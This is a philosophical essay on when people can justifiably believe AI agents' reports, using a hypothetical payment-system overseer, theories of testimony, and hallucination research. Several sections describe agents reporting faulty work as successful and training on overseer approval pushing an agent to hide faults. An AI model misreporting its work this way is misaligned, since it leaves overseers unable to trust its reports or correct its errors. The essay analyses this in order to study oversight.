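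### Computers, robots and opaque systems

Tyler Burge had reached a related conclusion about computers by a different argument in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their program worked through so many cases that no human could check the proof. Burge thought that Appel and Haken's knowledge could still be a priori, meaning that its justification doesn't come from observation, although some philosophers had concluded that mathematicians now knew a theorem only as scientists know the result of an experiment. He holds that a person who understands something presented as true is entitled to accept it unless there is reason for doubt, even without having checked how often such sources are right.

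Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, think Burge was right about Appel and Haken's program because it simply automated human forms of mathematical reasoning. They deny that the argument extends to today's language models, which are opaque, unless a proof-checker that does automate such reasoning checks the output. Their distinction applies to the payment system, where the test-running program does mechanically what an engineer could do by hand, but the agent that describes the results is opaque. A reliabilist can trust both if both are accurate, but Duede and Davey's point suggests that people may better understand why the program is accurate.

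Wheeler (2020), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, asks whether what we learn from robots is more like what we learn from a person or from a sundial, and argues that at least some robots can testify. His test is whether the source can deceive, which instruments cannot. But the ability to deceive makes a source in one respect worse to rely on than a sundial. A deceiver's errors, unlike a sundial's, turn up where nobody is likely to check, so a good record on checked reports would be weaker evidence about the rest. For those who don't want to settle what AI systems are, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, recommends treating them *as if* they were human testifiers, just as scientists reason from a model without taking it for the real thing.

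Juan Durán and Nico Formanek adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations in 2018, and Durán has since extended it to AI under the name "computational reliabilism". *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines this as the view that a person is justified in accepting a computational process's output as adequate for a task if and only if the process is reliable for that task. Instead of requiring anyone to see inside the system, the paper offers three groups of "reliability indicators".

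The first group covers technical performance, such as accuracy, the kinds of error a system makes, and how well it works when conditions change. The second covers how well the system captures the ideas of the field it is used in, including whether its target is the right one. The third is social and includes audits, stress tests, incident reports, open criticism, and whether anyone tells users when the system has changed. In the payment case, the overseer would want something from each group: the agent's record of false reports, some grounds for thinking that passing tests mean correct charges, and a warning from the company before it swaps one model for another. No single indicator is enough, and one that once looked convincing may become less so as methods and standards change.

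It isn't quite clear what the indicators are for. On the definition, the system's reliability justifies the user, who could be justified without having heard of the indicators. But Ferrario and colleagues want to help patients, managers and regulators decide when to accept an output, and these people need to consult the indicators to do so. They are then weighing evidence about a source, which is what reductionists said hearers should do.

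Ferrario and colleagues also apply the definition to a person and an AI system working together. This fits the overseer's case, because the people who run the payment system rely on her and the agent together. Adding a human check may not make the pair more reliable than the agent alone. Ferrario and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that such pairs often beat people working alone but on average did not beat the better of the two partners. On prediction tasks, the pairs did significantly worse than the better partner. An overseer who overrules accurate reports on a hunch would make the pair less reliable.

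### Which process counts?

The reliabilist view requires us to say how reliable a process is, but any belief comes from many processes at once. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, considers someone who looks out of the window and believes there is a dog outside. We could describe the process as vision, as vision of a dog, or as vision of an animate creature in good light on a Tuesday afternoon. Each may have a different success rate, so whether the belief counts as knowledge can depend on which description we choose. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

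Suppose an agent has reported on 1,000 tasks. It succeeded at 940 and reported all of those as successes. It failed at 60, admitted 30 of the failures, and reported the other 30 as successes.

| | Agent reported success | Agent reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 940 | 0 |
| Task failed | 30 | 30 |

Of the agent's 1,000 reports, 970 (97%) were accurate, but only half of its reports on failed tasks were. A reliabilist has to decide which of these figures bears on the overseer's belief that her task succeeded.

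Her belief comes from a report of success, so the natural process to consider is believing such reports. Of the 970 reports of success, 940 (96.9%) were true. The 50% figure can't be the reliability of any process she could use, because she would first have to know that the task had failed. Most people would count 96.9% as reliable, so on the obvious reading the reliabilist sides with the developer.

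But nearly all of that accuracy comes from the agent's skill at the tasks rather than from its reporting. If the agent had reported success every time, it would still have been right 94% of the time. Admitting half its failures raised the overseer's chance of being right to about 97%.

This matters when the tasks get harder. Suppose the agent moves on to work at which it succeeds only half the time, and it still admits half its failures. Out of 1,000 tasks, it would now truthfully report 500 successes and falsely report 250, so a report of success would be right only 67% of the time. The agent still admits failures at the same 50% rate, but the overseer's belief that her task succeeded, which looked well justified before, now looks shaky. That rate therefore does bear on her belief, indirectly, because she needs it to work out how reliable a report of success is on a task like hers. It also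 bears on whether she knows that the task succeeded. Robert Nozick held that a person knows something only if, had it been false, she would not have believed it by the same method. If the overseer's task had failed, there would have been only a 50% chance of the agent telling her. Nozick's condition is different from modal safety, which concerns whether her actual belief could easily have been false.

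So she should presumably look at twelve-hour tasks rather than all tasks, and perhaps only at those on payment systems, or those that involve refunds. If she keeps narrowing the process, it will eventually have only one instance, hers, and be either 100% or 0% reliable depending on whether the report is true. Goldman saw this difficulty. He thought that we ordinarily describe processes in broad terms, and admitted that he couldn't say exactly how broad. He tentatively suggested that a process should accept inputs with any content. Otherwise, if the Pope were infallible, "believe whatever the Pope asserts" would justify the beliefs it produced, which he thought wrong. Applied strictly, this restriction would also rule out "believe whatever this agent reports". The overseer could then consider only the reliability of inference in general, which doesn't help anyone choose between agents.

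A statistician would sensibly tell her to use the narrowest class of similar tasks that has enough records to count. But that choice depends on which records she happens to have, while on the reliabilist view her justification should depend on how accurate the process is, regardless of what anyone has recorded. So a reliabilist can't use the 1,000 reports to determine whether she is justified until someone gives a principled reason for grouping them one way rather than another.

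A related problem appears only in one of Goldman's footnotes. A long series of reliable steps can be very unreliable as a whole, yet the final belief would count as justified under his principles. If an overseer's approval depends on twenty reports all being true, each is 97% likely to be true, and their errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are true is about 54%. Goldman replied that the ordinary idea of justification developed without anyone noticing such cases, and that a theory meant to improve on that idea could be stricter. Overseers of agents that pass work to other agents will need that stricter theory.

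### The clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 that reliability isn't enough, however one measures it. In his example, a man called Norman is clairvoyant, and his clear hunches are always right. He has never checked them, and he has no evidence for or against his having such a power. He has a hunch that the President is in New York, and believes it. BonJour thinks this belief is irrational, even though the process that produced it is perfectly reliable. If Norman believes that he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the President is, and he ought to drop the belief.

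If an unfamiliar model happens to be accurate, an overseer who believes all its reports is in much the same position as BonJour's reliable clairvoyant. If BonJour is right, the model's accuracy doesn't make her justified in believing them.

Goldman had already considered a similar case, in which Jones has good memories of being seven years old. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia at that age and that he invented these memories. Jones keeps believing his memories anyway. His memory is reliable, but it seems wrong to call the beliefs justified. Goldman therefore added a condition that the believer must have no other reliable process available that, if also used, would have led them to give up the belief. Jones had such a process, since he could have thought about what his parents told him. This condition is the reliabilist version of the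 no-defeater requirement. Goldman had in mind processes like recalling evidence one already has and working out what follows from it, not collecting new evidence.

This deals with Norman's case if reflecting on his situation would lead him to give up the hunch, as BonJour thinks it should. But then Norman's justification depends on how things look from his own perspective, which reliabilists had hoped to leave out.

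Others have redefined "reliable". One proposal is to judge a process by how well it works in our world or in normal ones, where people who trust such hunches are usually wrong. This handles the Norman case but, as Beddor shows, it does badly with one of Keith Lehrer's. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. He believes that it is exactly 74.5 degrees and has no idea why. Nobody has general beliefs about whether such devices work, and a device like this will be reliable in any world where it is installed and works as designed.

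Jack Lyons instead attributes the problem to the origin of the process. On his view, beliefs that don't rest on inference are justified only if they come from a system shaped by both learning and inborn constraints, which rules out an implant. He imagines a species that evolved clairvoyance and uses it as we use our eyes, and its members do seem justified in believing what they "see". But Beddor imagines a cousin of theirs who was born without the power and acquired a better version an hour later from radioactive waste. It would be strange if that hour made her clairvoyant beliefs less justified than her relatives' for the rest of her life.

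The requirement that there be no defeater is the most useful part of the view for an overseer. Most overseers know that AI agents sometimes report success on work they haven't done. A sensible person who recalled this would hesitate to trust an untested model. So by Goldman's condition, an overseer isn't justified in believing a new model, even if it is accurate, until she has some reason to think it doesn't share this problem. A reductionist would tell her much the same. But Goldman's condition has the awkward result that an overseer who had never heard of false reports might be justified in believing the model when her better-informed colleague isn't. Some reliabilists may accept that, but most would surely add that an overseer has a duty to know such things.

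Lackey describes another way a hearer can go wrong with a good source. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said, even with overwhelming evidence that Kevin was lying. Kevin knows he is moving to Brooklyn and tells Quinn so, but Quinn still doesn't come to know it. An overseer who would approve the change whatever the monitoring logs showed is in Quinn's position, no matter how good her agent is.

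### The payment system

The overseer has three reports, and the processes that produced them may differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose that, on tasks like this one, the agent is right 97% of the time when it reports that all tests pass. Then, unless she has evidence against this report, she is justified in believing it, even if the agent doesn't believe it and nobody at the developer has promised that it's true. The agent also reports that it changed nothing outside the billing module and explains why it rewrote the refund routine. The 97% figure doesn't cover these two reports, so the accuracy of each kind has to be assessed separately. If the agent's explanations of this kind are usually wrong, she isn't justified in believing this one, however sensible it sounds.

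She may be unable to tell which of these situations she is in. Suppose that on Monday night the company replaces the model with a cheaper one that reports false successes far more often. The reports look the same, and nobody tells her. By the reliabilist's standard, her beliefs were justified on Monday but aren't on Tuesday, though she reads and reasons exactly as before. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Their usual example is a woman who seems as justified as we are in believing what she sees, even though a deceiving demon produces her every experience. Some reliabilists answer that such a person is merely blameless rather than justified, like a driver who breaks the speed limit because her speedometer has just failed. That seems a reasonable description of the overseer on Tuesday, though the company has no excuse for changing the model without telling her.

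Even on Monday, being justified in believing the report doesn't settle whether she should approve the change. Vallor and Wu (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, argue that people implicitly take a reliabilist view of machine learning, and that a system's reliability can't provide the moral justification that some uses need. In the example, about three in every hundred changes that the agent reports as successful are failures. Customers are entitled to more than a good average, so someone has to decide whether that rate is acceptable for code that charges their cards.

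## The view that a source must not be easily wrong

Suppose again that the agent is right 97% of the time when it reports that all tests pass, and that this report is true. The reliabilist thinks the overseer is justified in believing it. Duncan Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, would say that if she relies only on the report, she doesn't know that the tests pass. He grants that generative AI is very likely to give accurate answers, but denies that trusting it can lead to knowledge, because its answers could too easily have been false. He expects the same to be true of agents, since they are built on generative AI, but he doesn't argue for this.

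Pritchard's argument depends on modal safety, the condition that a belief, formed in the same way, could not easily have been false. He introduces the idea with a thrill-seeker who dangles from a penthouse. The man may come to no harm, but he would die if he lost his grip. When he watches television indoors, he also comes to no harm, but he could not easily fall. Pritchard calls an outcome fragile when it could easily have failed to occur, and a belief's truth can be fragile in this way. Someone who glances at a stopped clock showing 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14 forms a true belief, but the same glance a minute later would have produced a false one.

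### The parachute and the lottery ticket

Pritchard uses the example of a parachute to distinguish safety from reliability. The parachute opens 99% of the time, but a design flaw means that it comes close to failing every time someone pulls the cord. He thinks no sensible person would trust it, however good its record. He says skydivers carry a reserve because two parachutes could not easily both fail.

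This example proves less than it seems to. Most of us would refuse a parachute that failed once in a hundred jumps, because a 1% chance of death is far too high. If another model worked perfectly when packed properly, but the factory packed it wrongly one time in a hundred, a skydiver would have no reason to prefer either model. The reserve doesn't help Pritchard's case much either. If each parachute fails independently once in a hundred jumps, both will fail once in ten thousand, so carrying two also makes the jump more reliable.

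Pritchard's lottery example is better. A woman believes that her ticket has lost, and her only reason is that the odds against it were enormous. She is right, and the chance that she was wrong was perhaps one in ten million, but few philosophers would say she knows the ticket has lost. She could come to know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, even though newspapers surely print mistakes more often than once in ten million times. His explanation is that her belief based on the odds would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently, whereas the newspaper takes great care to print the right numbers. If the example works, no error rate, however low, is enough by itself for knowledge.

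### Does a 1% error rate show fragility?

Two sources can have the same error rate even though one could more easily be wrong in a given case. Suppose two agents each report accurately 99% of the time. The first is wrong only when it meets one unusual testing tool, whose output it always misreads. The second has a 1% chance of making a false report on any task, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. An overseer whose company has never used the tool can rely on the first agent without much danger of error, whereas any true report from the second might have been false.

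Asking the same question again can expose this second kind of fragility. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn, but even a correct date would have been right only by luck. Getting the same answer every time wouldn't show that it was true, since a model may repeat the same mistake.

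It is still unclear whether a 1% chance of error means that the second agent's reports could "easily" have been false. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, suggests counting an error as a nearby possibility when its probability is above some threshold. The threshold might be 1% or 5%, but it can hardly be as low as one in ten million, so on this view the woman with the lottery ticket would know that she had lost. Pritchard needs a different measure, and he seems to judge by how little would have to change for the belief to be false. That measure seems too strict, because the second agent's reports could then "easily" have been false even if it made only one false report in ten million, so long as a single unlucky choice of word was enough to cause it.

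Perhaps the best reading is that an error could not easily happen if several separate things would have to go wrong first. A reporter may well mistype a lottery number, but an editor would also have to miss the mistake for it to be printed. This explains why the newspaper is a better source than the odds, and why a skydiver with a reserve parachute is safer than one without. It also means that an overseer can make her beliefs less easily wrong by adding safeguards, even if she can't improve the agent.

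### Pritchard's grounds for calling AI fragile

Pritchard's most familiar evidence is that generative AI invents things, including sources that don't exist. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, three popular chatbots each gave a different wrong title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Inventions like these show that AI systems make surprising mistakes, but Pritchard also has to show that their true answers could easily have been wrong.

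He next points out that AI systems can describe pictures very well, but that changes too small for a person to notice can lead them to a completely wrong description. At UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Nikolaj Pedersen used the same sort of evidence, from research into adversarial examples, to argue that many true beliefs based on AI fail the safety condition and so aren't knowledge. Adversarial examples are inputs that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a system go wrong.

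Vandenburgh had given a reason to doubt this inference in 2023, although he too thinks that trustworthy AI must meet the safety condition. He points out that a small change in the data can require a large change in the world, and that the reverse is also true. If a hospital patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, almost every pixel of the X-ray might be different, but nothing unusual would have happened. If a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of an infected patient's, the system would receive the same image for both, but somebody would have had to break into the hospital's records. People can be fooled by mules painted to look like zebras, but we can still know that the animals at an ordinary zoo are zebras. Vandenburgh argues that possible attacks count against a system only if they are likely where it is used.

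That seems right, and it makes the image evidence much weaker. An agent that reads web pages strangers can edit may well encounter text written to mislead it. The agent on the payment system is less likely to encounter such text if it works only with the company's own code.

Vandenburgh's main example is more worrying because it involves no attack. A hospital trains a system to detect Covid from chest X-rays, taking images of infected patients from one collection and of uninfected patients from another. The system does very well in tests, partly because it has learned that the two collections leave different amounts of space above the patients' shoulders. It might do well in practice too, but it would sometimes be right for the wrong reason. Researchers investigated this by combining healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients' images, and the system did worse on the combined images.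 An overseer could similarly break a test on purpose, run the agent again, and see whether it still reports that all tests pass. If it does, its earlier reports probably depended more on how such reports usually end than on the test results.

Pritchard's deepest objection is that generative AI shows "epistemic indifference", a phrase he takes from Johan Fredrikzon. A mistaken expert was trying to be accurate, and a liar hides what he believes. Pritchard says generative AI does neither, since it usually withdraws an invention as soon as a user challenges it. But models do not always concede when challenged, as a later section describes, and their training may explain why they often do. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that developers train models on human ratings, and that raters prefer responses that agree with them. A model trained this way might withdraw true answers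 just as readily, so its retractions are weak evidence of how it produced the answers.

A source can also be indifferent to the truth without being easily wrong. A thermometer has no interest in the truth, but a good one could not easily be wrong about the temperature. Pritchard himself says that generative AI, in its indifference to the truth, is more like a thermometer than a liar. To show that generative AI is a worse source than a thermometer, he needs evidence about its errors.

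### Errors that spread to other questions

Whether an AI system's fragility on some questions prevents people from learning from it on others depends on what we count as forming a belief in the same way. Vandenburgh's version of the condition considers only nearby situations in which someone holds the *same* belief, which is too narrow for mathematics. If a model guesses that 17 × 23 is 391, the belief could not have been false, because 391 is the right answer in every possible situation, but it was still a lucky guess. The condition therefore has to cover other answers that the same method might have produced, and it is hard to say how many. Reliabilists have much the same difficulty in choosing which process to measure.

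Errors on similar questions can keep a true belief from being knowledge. In a well-known case from Goldman, a man drives through an area full of papier-mâché fronts that look exactly like barns. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and correctly believes it is a barn. Most philosophers have thought that he doesn't know this, since he could easily have been looking at a fake. Vandenburgh gives a medical version, in which a system can't tell SARS from Covid. Its Covid diagnoses may be perfectly good where SARS is very rare, but in a hospital with many SARS patients, even the correct ones could easily have been wrong.

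But the fake barns don't prevent the driver from knowing that there is a cow in the field. In the same way, a model that invents obscure people's birthdays may still be a good source on the capital of France.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, explain why errors should cluster like this. They imagine giving a model a list of statements, half of them true and half plausible errors chosen at random, and using the probabilities it assigns to them to sort the true from the false. They prove that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate when sorting the list, apart from two corrections that are usually small for facts like birthdays. A good model will missort few statements about spelling, which has patterns. Because birthdays have no pattern, the model can sort statements about a birthday that never appeared in the training text no better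 than chance. It would missort about half of them, and nearly every date it generated would be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

These results concern models after their first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. Developers then train them further, and could in principle teach them to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the model's average score only when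 it was more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising admissions of uncertainty. They argue that adding a few more tests for invented facts would not be enough while all the others reward guessing.

This also suggests a more ordinary account of what Pritchard calls indifference. A student who bluffs in an exam would have written the correct answer if she had known it. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models contain signals of their own uncertainty, so at least some of the models' bluffing may be avoidable.

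### Do all models guess?

Some models guess far more than others. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests factual recall with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It measures guessing as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, which also include those it answered partly right or not at all. In the autumn of 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. It was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

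These figures are easy to misread because they leave out the questions that a model got right. Suppose two models each answer 600 out of 1,000 questions correctly. The first answers 4% of the other 400 wrongly and declines the rest, so 16 of its 616 answers are wrong, or about 2.6%. The second answers 59% of them wrongly and declines the rest, so 236 of its 836 answers are wrong, or about 28%. Pritchard's concession that generative AI is reliable would be too generous for the second model.

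However, the questions are hard. The best accuracy score was 68%, and the firm had removed questions that had become too easy. The result also depends heavily on what a test measures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI first put GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2%, then changed it to 2%. On AA-Omniscience, the same model guessed 51% of the time.

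Pritchard could give a single verdict on generative AI even though the models guess on anywhere from 4% to 59% of the questions they can't answer. Safety is a condition that a source either meets or doesn't, and a model at 4% may fail it along with one at 59%. A low guessing rate also doesn't prove that a model's correct answers are stable, and the firm counts a lucky guess as correct. But Pritchard attributes the problem to the way generative AI works, and all these models are generative AI. If imitating human answers made every model a careless guesser, we would not expect one of them to guess about fifteen times as often as another.

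The rate can also change quickly within one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Pritchard allows that developers may one day fix the faults that make AI unsafe as a source, but he expects this of some later kind of AI. The fall in the rate suggests that developers can at least reduce the guessing in the present kind.

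*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof by Xu and others that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. This is the closest thing to a general argument for Pritchard's verdict, but no human informant is right about everything either, and we still learn from people. His verdict therefore looks right for some models on some kinds of question, but he hasn't shown that it holds for all of them.

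### The overseer's own checks

Pritchard's argument concerns someone whose only basis for a belief is that a generative AI reported it. He does not say that people can never gain knowledge by using generative AI. If someone also has independent support for the belief, her whole basis may be safe even though the AI alone is not.

Checking works well for the report that all tests pass. If the overseer reruns the tests, a false report will mislead her only if the rerun goes wrong too. After the rerun, though, she knows that the tests pass almost entirely from the tests rather than from the agent. The agent contributes more when it finds something that is hard to discover but easy to confirm, such as the one line in a large program that causes a fault.

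She doesn't have to run the checks herself. Suppose the company's software automatically reruns the tests and blocks any report of success that doesn't match the results. She may know nothing about this and simply believe what appears on her screen, but her belief could no longer easily be false. Pritchard counts editors' care in a newspaper's favor, so he should presumably count the safeguards around an AI system in its favor too. His argument then applies only to model reports without such safeguards, and many overseers receive reports that have them.

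Pritchard recommends being alert to hallucinations and ready to look for errors. Alertness helps only if looking would reveal the error. An overseer who closely reads the list of altered files, for example, won't find a changed database setting there. A second copy of the same model is also a doubtful safeguard, since it may have the same blind spots.

Checks on earlier reports give the overseer a reason to believe the next report, but unlike rerunning the tests, they do nothing to stop it from being false. Her only evidence for why the agent rewrote the refund routine is the agent's own explanation, so on Pritchard's view she doesn't know why, even if the explanation happens to be true.

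## The view that a report is evidence the overseer must weigh

On the evidential view, the main question for an overseer who can't check a report directly is how far it should change her mind. She treats the report like a gauge reading or the testimony of a witness she has never met, and lets it raise her confidence only as far as her independent reasons for relying on it allow. She doesn't have to settle whether the agent takes responsibility for its words, but she needs some idea of how often it would have written them if they were false.

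### What Fricker asks of a hearer

Fricker (1994) argues in *Against Gullibility* that hearers have no general right to assume, without evidence, that a speaker is trustworthy. Defenders of such a right argue that people plainly learn from one another's words but usually cannot confirm a speaker's trustworthiness independently, so they must be entitled to presume it. Fricker replies that hearers only need grounds for trusting a particular speaker about a particular statement, and she thinks they can often find them. She agrees that nobody could show testimony in general to be reliable without relying on testimony, since we all acquired our language and many of our beliefs about the world by simply trusting people as children.

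Those grounds have to support both the speaker's sincerity and his competence. A speaker is competent, in Fricker's sense, if his statement on this occasion would be true were it sincere. Even a careful person may lack competence on a matter that upsets him.

Fricker asks the hearer to stay alert enough that she would notice any signs of dishonesty or confusion. This doesn't require her to investigate a stranger before asking him the time. A hearer who does this may take the speaker to be sincere until something suggests otherwise. She may also take him to be competent on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own names or where they work. For anything harder, she needs to know something about his abilities.

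These allowances rest on facts about people, and Fricker says they would no longer apply in a community where those facts were different. An overseer therefore needs evidence before extending them to an AI agent. An agent that solves difficult problems may still be wrong about whether it ran a test, a mistake a human engineer would rarely make. Most of the signs that Fricker says a hearer watches for, such as a speaker's manner and tone of voice, are also missing from a written status update.

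Her advice about track records is more useful. She accepts that a record of confirmed statements is evidence, but thinks it is better to understand why the speaker said what he did. In a note she mentions Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects its feeder to bring food every morning because she always has, and is wrong on the day the feeder comes to kill it. An overseer who has a hundred accurate reports but no idea why they were accurate is in a similar position. Learning that the company's software copies the test results straight into the report would give the overseer good reason to expect the next report to be accurate too. The hundred reports are weaker evidence if the agent writes each one at the end of twelve hours without looking at the results again.

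### How far a report should move her

Fricker wants hearers to separate what they already know about a matter from what the speaker's word adds. If a reliable friend says something astonishing, the hearer should weigh the friend's reliability against the improbability of the claim. She shouldn't first mark the friend down for having made it, since she would then be counting the improbability twice. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, keeps the two apart:

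P(sound | report) = P(report | sound) × P(sound) ÷ [P(report | sound) × P(sound) + P(report | faulty) × P(faulty)]

Here "sound" means the change to the payment system works as it should, "faulty" means it doesn't, and the report is the agent's statement that all is well. The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability that the change is sound given that report.

Suppose that 90% of the agent's changes are sound, and that it reports "all is well" on 99% of those. If it also does so on 30% of the faulty ones, the report lifts the probability that this change is sound from 0.90 to 0.891 ÷ (0.891 + 0.030), or about 0.97. If it does so on 95% of the faulty ones, the result is 0.891 ÷ (0.891 + 0.095), which is about 0.90. The overseer has then learned almost nothing. Over 1,000 tasks, the two agents would produce these results:

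| | 30% agent | 95% agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sound change, reported as fine | 891 | 891 |
| Faulty change, reported as fine | 30 | 95 |
| Sound change, reported as a problem | 9 | 9 |
| Faulty change, reported as a problem | 70 | 5 |

When the 95% agent says that all is well, it is right nine times out of ten, but the overseer could have predicted that the change was sound with the same accuracy without the report. The strength of the report as evidence depends on the ratio between how often the agent says all is well when the change is sound and how often it says so when the change is not. For the 30% agent, the ratio is 0.99 to 0.30, or 3.3, which raises the odds that the change is sound from 9:1 to about 30:1. For the 95% agent, the ratio is barely more than 1, so the odds hardly move.

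Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, uses the same rule to argue that a discerning reader can learn from a rather poor source. Suppose that only 60% of a chatbot's statements are true, but its user correctly judges 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones, and believes only those that seem true to him. About 93% of the statements he believes will be true.

This is encouraging for users who know something about the subject. But if a user can sort true from false no better than chance, the figure stays at 60%, and an overseer who relies on a report because she can't examine the work may not do much better. Iizuka also cautions that chatbots may not give the signs that people give when they say something false, and that users who unconsciously treat a program as a person may look for the wrong signs.

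### Why training for approval makes reports less informative

People whose ratings help train a model can reward only what they can see. Suppose the overseer's ratings train the payment agent. She gives it 1 point when she approves a change, 0.3 when it admits a fault, and nothing when she catches it reporting a faulty change as sound. If she catches fewer than 70% of the false reports, the agent scores higher on average by hiding a fault than by admitting it. Training reinforces whatever scores higher, so false reports become more common. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the agent wishing to deceive her.

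The training mainly raises the rate at which the agent reports faulty changes as fine, from 30% towards 95%. It has little effect on reports about sound changes, because the agent already says that nearly all of them are fine. In the table, each agent writes 100 faulty changes, but the 30% agent reports 79 problems and the 95% agent only 14. An overseer who saw this drop would probably think that the agent's work was getting better. The agent's warnings would also become less reliable, since 70 of the 79 were correct but only 5 of the 14.

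Human raters tend to prefer agreement, which adds to the effect. Developers can counteract it by planting faults in some of the training tasks. They will then know when a report is false, even if an ordinary overseer wouldn't, and can reward the agent for admitting the fault. So training to please an overseer makes reports uninformative to the extent that the reward depends on how things look to her.

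### Why a sentence is unlike a gauge reading

An overseer might read the agent as she reads a fuel gauge. According to Iizuka, the philosopher Ernest Sosa holds that people can learn from an instrument only if it is reliable in the circumstances and they have some good basis for assuming so. A user may have seen the instrument work repeatedly, or other people may have told her that it works.

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller objected that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so on Sosa's account nobody would be justified in believing what a clock shows. Iizuka answers that someone who looks at a clock showing 1:55:06 normally comes to believe only that it is about 1:55. People always interpret an instrument's output, allowing for its errors.

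An overseer can easily skip working out what a sentence indicates, because the sentence is already worded as something to believe. Iizuka therefore classifies beliefs by how the recipient takes the output. Someone who accepts it at face value regards the source as a testifier, while someone who works out what it indicates regards the source as an instrument. A person can take either attitude to the same chatbot. On the evidential view, overseers should regard an AI system as an instrument. When an agent writes "All tests pass", the overseer should conclude, perhaps, that the tests the agent ran last probably passed.

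Even then, she can't interpret the agent's reports quite as she would a gauge's readings. A fuel gauge measures one thing, so a driver who has learned that hers reads a little high can allow for it. An agent can write about anything, so no single correction will work for all its reports. Its answer may also change if she words her question differently.

Fricker considers a purely statistical way of learning from speech, which she calls the "barometer" approach: looking for correlations between the sounds creatures make and the state of the world, without treating the creatures as agents or the sounds as statements. Fricker doesn't count this as learning from testimony and thinks it would be of very limited use with human language. The overseer avoids part of this limitation because she understands English, so she can count "the suite is green" and "no failures" as the same report and keep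 one record for both. But she is then relying on what the words mean, which reading a barometer doesn't require.

Freiman thinks this mixture calls for a new category, and in 2023 he proposed "technology-based beliefs". These come from something non-human, like beliefs based on instruments, but through statements in ordinary language, like beliefs based on testimony. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024), he adds the related concept of AI-testimony. A system gives AI-testimony when its output states or implies a proposition, AI generated the output with no person directly involved, and receiving it is much like receiving a statement from a human. The payment agent's report qualifies, but a defibrillator's recorded voice doesn't, and neither does a phone reading out a text from someone's brother. Freiman directs questions about intention,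 trust and responsibility to the people and institutions behind the system.

The category doesn't help the overseer decide what to believe. Iizuka objects that Freiman has given no real account of when technology-based beliefs are justified. The later definition has much the same gap. Under it, a person obtains knowledge by AI-testimony if the three conditions hold and the statement is true. Taken literally, this means a user could gain knowledge from a chatbot's lucky guess at a birthday. Presumably Freiman means to describe a kind of source and leave the standard for knowledge to other theories.

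John Greco is more open about which category to use. At the UC Irvine conference he discussed four models of how people might come to know things from generative AI: as an external instrument, an artificial agent, part of an extended agent, or a member of a group agent. In the payment case, an instrument model would have the overseer read the system's output much as she reads a gauge, while an artificial agent model would treat the system as a source with abilities of its own. An extended agent model would count it as part of her own thinking, like a notebook she always carries, and a group agent model would attribute the knowledge to the two of them as a team. Greco suggests that different models may suit different technologies. That seems sensible, since the program that runs the tests is much more like an instrument than the agent that describes them is. But the choice of model won't change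 how often the reports are false. Even if the agent counts as part of the overseer's own thinking, it will still report that all is well for about 30% of faulty changes.

Another speaker there, Ted Mark, treated a language model as reporting what some expert would say. On his account, a user is justified in believing the output if the expert is an authority on the subject and has asserted the claim, the model reliably reports that assertion, and the user justifiably believes that it does. The last condition is close to what Fricker asks of hearers. The account works best for matters on which an expert has already spoken. It can't cover the report that the tests pass, because no expert has said anything about the code being tested.

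### The usual signs of a good source

People often judge an unfamiliar source without statistics. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, examines five ways of doing this online and finds that none works well for chatbots. He does believe some machine reports, such as a shop website's notice that an item is out of stock.

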